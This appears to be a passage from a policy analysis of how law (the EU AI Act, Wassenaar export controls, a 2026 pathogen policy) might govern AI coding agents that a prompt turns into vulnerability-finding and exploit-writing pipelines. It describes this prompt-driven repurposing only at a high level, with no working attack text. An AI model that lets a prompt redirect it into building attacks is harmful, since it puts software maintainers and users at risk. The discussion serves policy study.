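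The released agent would probably be exempt from most of the Act's duties anyway. The Act largely exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk or covered by its bans or transparency rules. Searching software for flaws is not in itself a high-risk use under the Act. An exploit the agent writes is not an AI system, so the Act does not regulate its publication.

Under the Act, makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Act's introductory text mentions offensive cyber capabilities among the risks to consider. Releasing a model under an open-source licence does not remove these duties. So if a university publishes a harness that works with somebody else's model, most of the responsibility under the Act falls on the model's maker, who may never have seen the harness.

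### When a new prompt makes an attack tool

A prompt can turn a general-purpose agent into an attack pipeline without any change to its code, as it did in most *Claudini* runs. A law could try to cover such systems by describing the tool, as Wassenaar does, or by describing what someone is trying to produce with it, as the 2026 pathogen policy does.

A law that describes the tool is more predictable, because a researcher can compare a harness with the export-control entries before sending it abroad. It also leaves general-purpose software free of controls. Lawmakers should be wary of giving up this predictability, since even the 2013 text, which was aimed at spyware, accidentally covered a lot of defensive work and took four years to fix.

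The export-control test "specially designed or modified" works poorly for a coding agent whose user has typed a new instruction. The agent's designers built it to write software. Someone could argue that the prompt modifies it, but then an agent could become a controlled item in the middle of a conversation, and export offices could not track such changes.

A rule about outcomes handles the change of prompt much better, because it can cover a user who now wants working attacks even though the software is the same. It also doesn't need a new entry each time researchers invent another kind of pipeline. But somebody has to judge which outcomes are likely and how bad they would be. The scientists complaining about the pathogen policy already find this hard, even though they apply for grants and reviewers can examine their plans before an experiment starts, a check that doesn't exist for someone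 changing a prompt at home.

The outcome rule also risks being too broad. Any good coding model could find serious flaws, so a test based only on what a system might do would cover nearly all such models. The June order against Anthropic, which covered whole models, was an extreme example.

Outcome-based rules work better for prompt-driven systems, provided they apply to deliberate work by identifiable people and not to everything a model might be able to do. A funder could require any team that has used an agent to search for attacks to measure how much its harness adds to the bare model before releasing the harness. The rule should keep the 2017 exemption for reporting flaws, so that teams can warn a maintainer without waiting for a review. The rule would cover a university's new attack pipeline even if the pipeline consisted of a public coding agent and one page of instructions. An anonymous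 criminal who wrote the same page would escape the rule, and the main obstacles would still be the model maker's safeguards and the ordinary laws against breaking into computers.
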